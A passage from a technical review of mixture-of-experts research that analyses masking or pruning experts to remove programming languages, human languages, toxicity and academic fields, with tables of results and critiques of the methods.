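where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One success in 200 attempts earns 50% for the exercise, two earn 75% and five earn 97%. Under pass@1, which measures the chance that a single attempt works, the same results would earn 0.5%, 1% and 2.5%. A mask that only made correct Python rarer could ruin pass@1 and leave much of pass@100 intact. When pass@100 falls to nearly zero, the model almost never writes a working program even in 200 attempts, so the ability is close to unreachable by ordinary sampling.

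The table shows each loss next to the model's starting score. Losses are in percentage points, and selectivity is calculated from the rounded losses.

| Language masked | Experts masked | Score before | Score after | Target loss | Share of score lost | Average loss in the other five | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | 30.6 | 97% | 1.1 | 28 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | 26.6 | 94% | 1.1 | 24 |
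| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | 15.7 | 93% | 0.6 | 26 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | 20.4 | 71% | 1.8 | 11 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | 15.2 | 55% | 1.8 | 8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | 9.1 | 30% | 1.4 | 6.5 |

For Python, selectivity is 30.6 / 1.1, or about 28. For JavaScript, it is 9.1 / 1.4, or 6.5. The higher ratios are sensitive to small changes, because MultiPL-E has only about 160 exercises per language and a loss of 1.1 points is less than two exercises. If the average loss in the other languages had been half a point larger, Python's selectivity would have been about 19.

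The starting scores matter as much as the ratios. Lua and C++ lost almost the same number of points, but Lua started with only 17 and ended near zero, while C++ kept nearly half of its score.

Each language's score dropped most under its own mask. The side effects on other languages were small, but 26 of the 30 changes were losses, so they don't look like noise. Masking Java lowered Python by 5.3 points, masking C++ lowered Python by 3.5, and masking JavaScript lowered PHP by 3.1. Masking Python lowered Lua by 2.9 points, about a sixth of its score.

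Park and colleagues masked more than twice as many experts for JavaScript as for any other language, yet JavaScript lost the least. History was similar among the academic subjects, with many experts masked but no large loss.

The paper prints the model's answers to three Python exercises before and after the removal. The masked model could still write text that looked like code, but it had moved away from Python. When asked to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together, the original model wrote a correct pair of loops, while the masked model wrote a shell script that starts a database and a web server. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, the masked model wrote a C-style main function that called the requested function on the prompt's two example inputs. For the third exercise, it produced another usage example and a copyright notice.

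### Why a language might be easier to remove than a subject

Averaged over the six languages, the target loss is 19.6 points and the collateral loss 1.3, for a selectivity of about 15. Monet's academic subjects had the same average selectivity. The masks removed languages more completely than subjects. They removed 72% of the model's score in the target language, compared with about a quarter of its margin above guessing in the target subject.

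One explanation is that almost every token has visible signs of its language. Python has its own keywords, punctuation and layout, so a router can identify it from nearly any stretch of a program. A biology question consists mostly of ordinary English words, and answering it takes reasoning that chemistry and medicine also need. The router would therefore have much more opportunity to assign separate experts to a language than to a subject. Park and colleagues did not test this, so it remains a hypothesis.

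The examples of CodeMonet's language experts fit this, because they track spelling and punctuation. One Python expert responds to the closing quotation mark and full stop before "format" or "join", and another to the word "from" at the start of an import line. A Java expert responds to the closing angle bracket in types such as "Observable<Integer>", and a C++ expert to the letters "ST" in capitalised constants. CodeMonet also has an expert that responds to text strings in several programming languages. The assignment rule would probably leave such an expert switched on no matter which language the researchers removed, which would help preserve the model's ability in the other five.

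The ranking in the table offers some further support. Python and Lua look unlike the other four languages. C++, Java and JavaScript share braces, semicolons and many keywords, and they kept the most. PHP has much of the same syntax and still lost 94%, but it marks every variable with a dollar sign. Six languages are too few to settle the question, and this interpretation was formed after seeing the results.

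The type of test may also account for some of the difference. A program fails if one token is wrong, whereas a model can still pick the right multiple-choice answer when its predictions are much less accurate. If a model writes a 50-token function and gets each token right 99% of the time, 61% of its attempts succeed, but at 90% only 0.5% do. The models that Ali and colleagues compressed showed the same gap between multiple-choice questions and code. This effect would exaggerate the losses in the target language, but it can't explain why scores in the other five languages, which were tested just as strictly, barely changed.

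The masks were also larger, averaging 5.1% of experts, compared with 2.3% for subjects. A fairer comparison would mask the same share of experts in one model and test both languages and subjects with written answers. Human languages are another check because they also differ on the surface, and researchers have studied them in models with ordinary routers.

### Where ordinary models keep their language-specific experts

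Early evidence was discouraging. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022), a study of pruning Meta's 200-language translation model, describes earlier work on a different model. Experts in that model's encoder, the part that reads the input, had specialised, but not by language. The researchers thought this was because the model routed each token separately and balanced the load across experts.

Newer models show more separation, but the amount varies by model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how two base models, each with 128 experts per layer, route Hebrew and English.

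| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Qwen | 28 | 44 | 56 |

The counts average each expert's preference over all layers. Expert 5 in one layer has no connection to expert 5 in the next, so the averaging probably hides some specialisation. The comparison covers only Hebrew and English, so a "Hebrew-specific" expert might also process Arabic or any other language that isn't English.

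Pruning for translation suggests that different languages rely on many of the same experts. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) pruned GPT-OSS separately for four languages and compared which experts each version kept. The overlap was far above chance at every level of pruning. Some of the shared experts may serve translation in general more than any particular language, but removing every expert that one version relies on would still damage the other three.

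Pruning experts can also unintentionally make a model worse at a language. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's Lithuanian gets worse when developers choose which experts to prune by running English text through it.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 900 reading-comprehension items in each of several languages and recorded how often each expert ran. The mix of experts was most similar across languages in the middle layers and differed more towards the first and last layers. Related languages, and languages with a common script, had more similar routing than distant ones. Chen and colleagues note that the pattern by depth agrees with *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar and colleagues, October 2025).

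They also counted experts that were exclusive to one language. In each layer, they took the 15 experts used most for each of ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use, with all ten languages weighted equally. An expert can therefore count as exclusive to one language even when the others account for more than half of its use. For example, if 30% of Swahili tokens and 4% of tokens in each of the nine other languages use an expert, Swahili's share is 30 / (30 + 36), or 45%.

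These experts are common in the early layers, rare in the middle layers and common again near the end. European languages such as German and French have few of them. The paper is inconsistent about which languages have the most. The main text lists English and Chinese, but the appendix lists Swahili and Bengali, the languages with little training data.

### Masking a human language's experts

Counting experts shows which ones a model uses for a language, but not whether the model depends on them. Chen and colleagues tested this by masking one language's exclusive experts in five of the model's 48 layers at a time, either the first five, five in the middle, or the last five.

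The researchers used two main tests. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in several languages, and they recorded whether the model's answer was correct and whether it was written in the intended language. FLORES-200 is a translation benchmark, which they used to check whether the output was in the requested language. The table gives the effect of each mask on its own language, in per cent.

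| Language masked | Maths correct: no mask | Maths correct: early mask | Maths in right language: no mask | Maths in right language: late mask | Translation in right language: no mask | Translation in right language: late mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 99.1 | 82.1 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 97.6 | 24.8 | 99.6 | 46.4 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 65.7 |
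| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 12.4 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 99.6 | 73.7 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 85.6 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 3.6 | 90.8 | 13.1 |

Early masks hurt comprehension in the two languages with the least training data. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali. The model answered in those two languages slightly more reliably than before, but it kept misreading the problems. Accuracy in the other six languages fell by at most 5.6 points.

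Late masks instead changed the language in which the model answered. With its French experts masked, the model solved French problems about as well as before but wrote only 3.6% of its answers in French. Masking the German experts had the same effect. The model tended to switch to a dominant language or one closely related to the masked language, even when asked only to reproduce a text in its original language.

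Swahili doesn't fit this pattern. Under the late mask, the model still wrote 85.6% of its mathematics answers in Swahili, but its accuracy fell from 54.8% to either 20.4% or 30.4%, as the paper gives different figures in two places. The two sets of late-layer results also differ slightly for French and German, but both show accuracy in those languages staying within two points of the original.

A distinctive script does not predict the damage either. French and German, which share most of their alphabet with English, nearly vanished from the output, while Chinese lost only 6 points in the mathematics test and a third of its score in translation. If surface form explains why languages separate, it must include words and spelling as well as script. Some languages also have more exclusive experts than others, so their masks are larger, which may account for part of the variation.

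### What happened to the other languages

The early Swahili mask lowered Swahili's mathematics score by 48.0 points and the other seven languages' scores by 1.6 points on average. Its selectivity is therefore 30, slightly better than CodeMonet's for Python. The loss in the other languages was concentrated in Bengali, which fell by 12.0 points, while the remaining six hardly changed.

In the reverse test, masking Bengali's early experts also hurt both languages, lowering Bengali's score by 31.2 points and Swahili's by 20.4. The two languages belong to different families and use different scripts, so linguistic similarity is an unlikely reason. They may share experts that handle text that was rare in the training data. Swahili is also easily disrupted, losing between 2.4 and 7.2 points when the researchers masked the early experts of any of the other six languages. Chen and colleagues remark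 that masking one language's experts has little effect on another's performance, but this holds only for the well-resourced languages, not for these two.

Late masks were usually more precise. The French mask cut the share of mathematics answers in French by 84.4 points and the other languages' shares by 1.1 on average, a selectivity of about 78. The German mask was the exception. It cut German by 73.6 points, but it also cut Chinese by 26.8, Swahili by 10.8 and Japanese by 6.4. The average cut across all the other languages was 6.2, giving a selectivity of 12. This is not visible in the paper's summary table, which puts the average effect on other languages at close to zero. The German mask barely affected Chinese in the translation test, so the interference may depend on the task.

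Masking experts in the middle layers changed little, apart from a 6.8-point drop in Swahili mathematics. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the middle of the model works independently of language. But these layers have few exclusive experts, so the effect may be small because fewer experts were masked. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to mask the same number of experts at every depth.

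They also ran a steering experiment that left every expert available. To improve performance in weaker languages, they raised the raw scores of experts in layers 10 to 39 that English or Chinese shares with other languages. Average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 80.8% to 82.7% when they used the experts shared with English, and to 81.5% with those shared with Chinese. They report results at the best steering strength they found, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. Applying the same steering to the early or late layers lowered accuracy by about one point. The gains suggest that many languages use the same middle-layer experts to reason. If so, masking those experts to remove one language could harm the others.

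### Reading a language and writing it

For French and German, the successful masks removed the ability to write the language but left comprehension nearly intact. This might be enough for a company that wanted its model to stop writing French. It would do little to remove the model's ability to work with French text, since a user could still ask a question in French and get a correct answer in another language.

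The early masks came closer to removing comprehension, but only in Swahili and Bengali. On XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark that Chen and colleagues used as a second check, early masks lowered Greek by 9.0 points and English by 5.0, while Arabic, Russian and Turkish changed by less than 1.5. No mask stopped the model from using English, which it often fell back on when other languages failed. The experiments cover one model and only five layers at a time, so they don't show what would happen if a developer masked a language's early and late experts together.

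CodeMonet's results cover only writing code. MultiPL-E requires a finished program, and its prompts contain code, so a model could fail because it cannot read Python, cannot write it, or both. The printed examples weakly suggest that the masked model could still read Python but not write it, because its C-style answer used the right function name and inputs, though it could have copied these from the prompt. A better test would give the masked model a Python function and ask for the same function in Java. If it succeeded, CodeMonet would resemble Qwen with its late French experts masked.

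Neither group fine-tuned its masked model to see how quickly the language came back. If a masked model still understands the language, as Qwen3 does French, fine-tuning would mainly have to restore the choice of output language, which could take much less data than teaching the language again.

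## Removing toxic text from Monet

Toxic writing has no subject matter or syntax of its own, and appears in film reviews, football reports and comments on recipes. Park and colleagues tried to reduce Monet's toxicity by masking the experts that ran most on toxic text. Masking 4.1% of experts lowered the average toxicity score of the model's worst continuations by about a sixth and left its average benchmark score unchanged. Masking 14.4% lowered toxicity further but also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Even then, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for more than half of the toxic prompts.

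### Choosing the experts by correlation

Park and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. For each token, they recorded every expert's routing score alongside a toxicity score. The toxicity scores in this collection come from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two for each expert:

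r = Σ (gₜ − ḡ)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ (gₜ − ḡ)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)²)

Here gₜ is the expert's routing score on token t, sₜ is the token's toxicity score, and ḡ and s̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 if the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For example, if four tokens have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and an expert's routing scores on them are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.08 / 0.1, or 0.8.

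The researchers masked every expert whose correlation exceeded a threshold, trying thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so these thresholds correspond to only 4%, 1% and 0.25%. An expert that often runs on harmless text, and only slightly more often on toxic text, can pass the lowest threshold. The rule for academic subjects was stricter, requiring twice the routing probability of the runner-up subject.

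### Measuring toxicity

For the main test, the model continued about 1,200 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them. The researchers reported two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

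If the highest scores for two prompts are 0.9 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and toxicity probability is 50%.

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they can understate an improvement. If every continuation had the same independent chance q of being toxic, toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. The largest mask reduced toxicity probability from 92.6% to 56.4%, which would then mean that q fell from about 10% to 3%. These values of q are an illustration, not estimates for Monet, because real prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports the percentage of individual continuations that score below 0.5.

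The second test used ToxiGen, a dataset designed to include implicit hate speech, which expresses contempt without obvious slurs. The model wrote one 30-token continuation for each of 31,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. A separate classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, scored the continuations.

### Toxicity and general ability after masking

The table gives the results on RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the average accuracy over the eight benchmarks that Park and colleagues used to compare Monet with LLaMA.

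| Threshold | Experts masked | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.795 | 0.926 | 0.269 | 0.08 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 0.909 | 0.268 | 0.07 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 0.768 | 0.270 | 0.08 | 0.478 |
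| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 0.564 | 0.256 | 0.05 | 0.467 |

The ToxiGen masks have slightly different sizes.

| Threshold | Experts masked | Score on neutral prompts | Score on hateful prompts | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.035 | 0.642 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.033 | 0.643 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.473 |
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 0.027 | 0.430 | 0.455 |

Park and colleagues claim in their abstract that Monet can be made less toxic without degrading its general performance. The benchmark results support this for the 4.1% mask. Scores fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points on five of the eight benchmarks and rose by 0.8 on one, and all of these changes could be noise.

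The claim doesn't hold for the masks that reduced toxicity most. The 14.4% mask lowered the average score by 1.1 points and the 15.0% mask lowered it by 2.3, nearly four times the 0.6-point gap between this Monet and LLaMA in the same zero-shot test. The 15.0% mask lowered the score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, by 4.8 points. It also lowered the MMLU score from 35.2% to 33.6%, a loss of about a sixth of the model's margin above guessing.

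If 0.01 of toxicity counts as one point, selectivity is about 22 for the 14.4% mask and 9 for the 15.0% mask. These figures are not comparable with the ratios for subjects and languages, because toxicity scores and accuracy are different quantities. For the 4.1% mask, the collateral loss is too close to zero for a meaningful ratio.

Some of the printed continuations suggest that the model's writing got worse in ways that the eight benchmarks, which are all multiple-choice, did not detect. With the threshold at 0.1, the model completed "all men are" with "berserk". A toxicity classifier can also miss this kind of damage, because a sentence that makes no sense can still get a low toxicity score.

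The 4.1% mask also made no difference on non-toxic prompts, 8% of which still led to toxic continuations. *DExperts* (2021), an earlier detoxification method, steers a model with two others, one trained on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text. Its tests used only non-toxic prompts, because they represent a user who receives harmful output unexpectedly. On these prompts, only the 14.4% mask helped, lowering the rate to 5%.

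### Recognising toxic text and producing it

Even if an expert's activity correlates with toxic text, the expert may not cause the model to write it. The expert might instead help the model recognise insults, follow slang or dialect, or process topics that tend to attract abuse. These abilities are useful. For example, a model needs to recognise insults to moderate comments or to reply calmly to an angry customer.

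Some of the experts that Park and colleagues print as examples activate on non-toxic text. One labelled "Damn" activates on praise such as "pretty damn good". Another, labelled "Idiot", also activates on the start of "idolatrous". A third activates on "diseases", "cancers" and "infections" in health advice, yet its correlation with toxicity is 0.34, almost as high as the 0.35 of the "Idiot" expert. Masking this third expert seems more likely to affect medical text than insults. The "Idiot" and "Damn" experts activate most on the fragments "id" and "dam", when the model has already processed the beginning of the word, so they may help it to finish the word more than to choose it.

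The results give a further reason to doubt that correlation measures an expert's contribution to toxic output. If it did, masking the most correlated experts should have had the largest effect per expert. On ToxiGen, masking the top 1.4% had no effect, while extending the mask to 5.4% lowered the score by 13.9 points, or about 3.5 points for each additional 1% of experts. On RealToxicityPrompts, masking the top 1.0% lowered expected maximum toxicity by 2.8 points, and extending the mask to 4.1% lowered it by a further 3.5 points for each additional 1%. The most correlated experts may mainly recognise toxic text, or other experts may do the same work and compensate when these are masked.

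The researchers also used the same dataset to select experts and test the masks. The different mask sizes suggest that they recalculated the correlations for ToxiGen. Testing the RealToxicityPrompts mask on ToxiGen would show whether it reduces toxicity in general or only the kind found in RealToxicityPrompts.

Three controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Masking the same number of randomly chosen experts would show whether any loss of experts makes the output milder.
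- Asking the masked model to label comments as toxic or harmless would show whether it had also lost the ability to recognise toxicity.
- Measuring how well it predicts text by and about minority groups would show whether the mask had damaged a dialect or a topic.

Park and colleagues report none of these for Monet, but Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) ran the random control in *Whispering Experts* on ordinary models without a router, using "expert" to mean a single neuron. They selected neurons by how well each one's activation distinguished 500 toxic sentences from 2,000 non-toxic ones. Suppressing those neurons made the model's own writing less toxic. Suppressing random neurons in MPT-7B left toxicity almost unchanged and only made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Neurons chosen for recognising toxicity therefore also contributed to producing it, which supports the idea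 behind Monet's method. This also implies that suppressing them could weaken the model's ability to recognise toxicity, which the random control does not test.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) found the same contrast in the attention heads of a Mistral model, the parallel units that make up its attention. Intervening on selected heads reduced the number of toxic outputs, while intervening on random heads left it the same or increased it. The researchers also counted toxic words they had not used to select the heads, which guards against a selection that works only on the examples used to make it.

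General damage to a model does not reliably reduce its toxicity. When Suau and colleagues set more than about 2,000 neurons in MPT-7B to zero, toxicity began to rise. Monet's drop in toxicity is therefore less likely to be a by-product of damage, although only switching off randomly chosen experts in Monet itself could confirm this.

Suau and colleagues had more success with partial suppression. They multiplied each neuron's activation by

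α = 1 − 2(A − 0.5)

where A is the probability that a random toxic sentence activates the neuron more than a random non-toxic one does. A neuron with A = 0.75 keeps half of its activation, and neurons at or below 0.5 are unaffected. In Mistral-7B, this cut the RealToxicityPrompts score from 0.380 to 0.173 and left accuracy on common-sense questions at 57.2%. It reduced toxicity more than zeroing in five of the seven models they compared, but zeroing did better in Mistral-7B and Llama 2. A similar method for Monet would lower an expert's routing score in proportion to its correlation, so that weakly correlated experts kept most of their influence.

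### Why toxicity may involve more experts than a subject

Switching off 14.4% of Monet's experts cut toxicity probability to 56%. Removing a subject meant switching off an average of 2.3% of experts, and removing a programming language 5.1%. Part of the difference comes from the looser selection rule for toxicity, so the larger share does not prove that toxicity is more spread out across experts.

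A router can identify Python from its punctuation, but toxicity has no equally consistent sign, so toxic text may be harder to separate from other text. Toxicity includes threats, slurs, sexual harassment and contempt expressed in ordinary words, and it can occur in text on any subject. The same word can be an insult in one sentence and affectionate in another.

Research on ordinary models also suggests that toxicity has no fixed location. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) searched five models with one to three billion parameters for layers that responded differently to toxic and neutral prompts. These were among the first seven layers in TinyLlama, but layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. In both models, attention and the feed-forward networks responded at similar depths. Masking experts leaves attention unchanged, so it could miss part of the behaviour.

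Their edits suggest that the feed-forward networks are nevertheless the better target. Editing them lowered the share of outputs that one safety classifier labelled unsafe by 6.4 points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, while editing attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that disrupting attention made the models produce refusals, which the classifier mislabelled as toxic.

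One of their datasets, ParaDetox, could also improve the selection of experts in Monet. It pairs toxic sentences with neutral ones that mean nearly the same thing. An expert for diseases would run about equally on both sentences in a pair, so comparing the two sentences would exclude it.

### What automatic classifiers miss

On RealToxicityPrompts, the researchers used Perspective's scores both to choose which experts to mask and to judge how well the masks worked, so Perspective's errors affected both steps. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found this circularity throughout research on toxicity, which means a method can score well by reproducing the classifier's mistakes.

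Perspective misses implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argue against hate. In Monet, an expert that handles African-American English could therefore correlate with high toxicity scores, and masking it would look like an improvement. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in 2021 research on developers who used toxicity classifiers to filter training text. The filters removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups, which left the resulting models worse at understanding those groups.

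The continuations that Park and colleagues print show that a toxicity score can improve more than the text does. In one, the unmasked model wrote an insult that scored 0.77. With the smallest mask, it wrote the same insult with asterisks replacing most letters and scored 0.48, just below the cut-off for toxic text. In another, a description of a sexual assault became a description of a man being kicked and stomped on, and the score fell from 0.86 to 0.51.

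A score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a text is twice as harmful as one that scores 0.4. The scores also change over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not number the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Two papers' toxicity results may therefore differ because the tests were run on different dates.

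Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Researchers who repeat the RealToxicityPrompts test after that will need another classifier and must rescore the unmasked Monet with it too. Suau and colleagues had already switched to a RoBERTa classifier for this reason. Its agreement with Perspective had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the two would sometimes give different results on whether a mask had worked.

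## Removing subjects from ordinary mixture-of-experts models

Park and colleagues designed Monet's experts to separate by topic. Most developers use a mixture of experts to save computation, and their models have between 8 and a few hundred experts per layer, each much larger than Monet's. Researchers disagree about whether these experts specialise in subjects. The cleanest removal so far was in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. When researchers removed the experts it used mainly for one field (mathematics, coding or science), its score in that field fell by 8 to 12 points and its scores in the other two barely changed. The model still kept most of its ability in every field.

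### What ordinary experts specialise in

Earlier studies counted which experts run on which texts and found clear subject preferences in OLMoE but hardly any in Mixtral. Three papers from 2026 came to different conclusions. Do, Le and Tran, in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, concluded that every model they tried has subject experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks. Ye and colleagues consider single experts polysemantic and find clear meaning only in the sequence of experts that a token visits.

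| Work | Models | When an expert counts as specialised | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mixtral | It receives more of one field's tokens than an even share | Routing counts |
| *OLMoE* | OLMoE, with Mixtral for comparison | The same | Routing counts |
| Do and colleagues | Ten models, 3.8 to 120 billion parameters | It runs often in a field, mostly on tokens that matter to the model's predictions | Boosting one expert raised mathematics scores |
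| *The Expert Strikes Back* | Twelve models, with experts labelled in three | A one-sentence description predicts when it is active | Contributions to predicted words |
| Ye and colleagues | Six models, 7 to 106 billion parameters | The tokens that share it have related meanings | Probes and clusters of tokens |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. For example, an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX runs far more often on mathematics papers than on history books, so routing counts would make it a mathematics expert, while a one-sentence description would make it a bracket expert. Both labels are accurate, but a developer can't use either to predict what masking the expert will do, because that depends on whether other experts can do the same job. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models, since Mixtral and OLMoE gave different results under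 the same count.

### Boosting an expert compared with removing it

Do and colleagues began by finding the tokens in a question that most affect the model's predictions, using the gradient of its prediction error. They labelled the top 15–50% of tokens "domain-specific" and the rest "common". They then gave each expert a score:

score = P(runs | field) × [P(specific | runs) − P(common | runs)]

If an expert runs on 20% of a field's tokens and 60% of those are domain-specific, it scores 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. When the researchers tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert, all ten models did better, by 3% to 45%, on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

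The score is calculated for only one field at a time, so an expert that handles the important words in every field could rank top in mathematics, biology and law. The paper's tests on "non-target domains" are other exams in the same four subjects, so they don't show whether boosting the mathematics experts affects biology.

Some of the gains probably have little to do with subject knowledge. Boosting chemistry experts raised GPT-OSS-120B's chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%, but fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and a different steering method that boosts experts associated with reasoning raised it to 78.0%. These three methods probably produced similar gains because they fixed the same problem in the original model, such as a failure to finish its answers.

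One of their tests comes close to removing a subject. They multiplied the weights of 20 biology experts in GPT-OSS-20B by different factors and measured the biology score, which was 76.4% without steering. A factor of 5 raised it to 78.7%, and a factor of 50 lowered it to 68.0%. A factor of 0.1, which should nearly switch off the experts, gave 77.0%, although the score should have dropped if the model's biology knowledge depended on them. This suggests that boosting an expert can improve a subject even if the model doesn't need that expert for it. The evidence is weak, however, because the paper doesn't specify whether the factor applies to the final weights or to the raw scores, and multiplying a negative raw score by 0.1 would raise it.

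### Narrow tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back* labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3. For each expert, a language model read 20 passages in which the expert contributed strongly to its layer's output, then described the expert's role in one sentence. A second model used the description to separate ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

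Removing a subject is probably difficult because most experts, judging by their labels, handle something narrower than a subject. One OLMoE expert handles chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" and "-ase". Masking it might make the model misspell enzyme names in a biology answer but still describe chemical reactions correctly. Another handles the rules of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 handles the provinces and counties of Iran. A few cover something closer to a whole field, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and case law.

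To check that the labelled experts influence the output, the researchers wrote sentences designed to trigger 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected next word. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive in 80% of cases. The 80% figure is unremarkable, because OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts, so a randomly chosen one would be inactive 87.5% of the time. The contribution result is better evidence, but the model may still be able to predict the word without that expert.

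The paper's statistical argument for tasks over subjects is less convincing than the labels. The researchers sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's mix of groups differed from the layer's average. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. But merging groups can only hide differences, so finer groups tend to produce higher scores for any expert. The paper's random baseline corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

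### Paths of experts across layers

Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, plotting the top expert for each colon in all 48 layers. The routes differed visibly depending on whether the colon introduced something, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

They then grouped ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens in GPT-OSS-20B by their top expert in each of layers 8 to 16. Tokens that shared the same path through these experts often had related meanings in different languages. One path included "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, and another included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

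Paths are bound to be more specific than experts, because a path is defined by nine experts, one in each layer. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. Specificity alone therefore proves little. What the tokens in a group have in common is better evidence. When the researchers clustered tokens by the part of their vectors that affects the router's choices, ten tokens from the same cluster included 4.3 different ones on average. When they used the part that doesn't affect those choices, the average was 1.1, because almost every cluster consisted of a single token repeated. The router's choices therefore seem to depend more on meaning than on wording.

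If a subject consists of paths, masking single experts is an imprecise way to remove it. Suppose tokens were spread evenly over the 32 experts in a layer. Masking one expert would divert one token in 32, whatever its subject, and the other 31 experts would still process tokens on the unwanted subject. To block only the path for nutrition, a developer would need a rule that bars an expert only for tokens that arrived by a certain route, whereas an ordinary mask bars it for every token. Ye and colleagues suggest changing the part of the vector that the router reads, which could redirect a token without altering the rest of its vector. They leave open whether the two parts would stay separate in the model's later behaviour.

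### Removing one field's experts from DeepSeek-R1

A direct test is to remove the experts that are used for only one field. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. They ranked the experts in each layer by total routing score, separately for competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. The top 16 experts hardly overlapped between fields. The researchers then removed every expert that was in the top 128 for one field but not for either of the others.

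| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Coding only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

The target losses are 9.8 points in mathematics, 11.8 in science and 7.6 in coding. (The paper prints 6.6 for coding, which doesn't match its own scores.) Scores in the other fields changed by an average of 1.8 points, ignoring direction, with four gains and two losses. The net effect was an average gain of 0.4 points, so there was no collateral loss on average and selectivity has no meaningful value. In Park and colleagues' test on OLMoE, by contrast, the other subjects lost nearly half as much as the target. The DeepSeek-R1 results are good evidence that the model has experts that matter for one of these fields and not for the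 other two.

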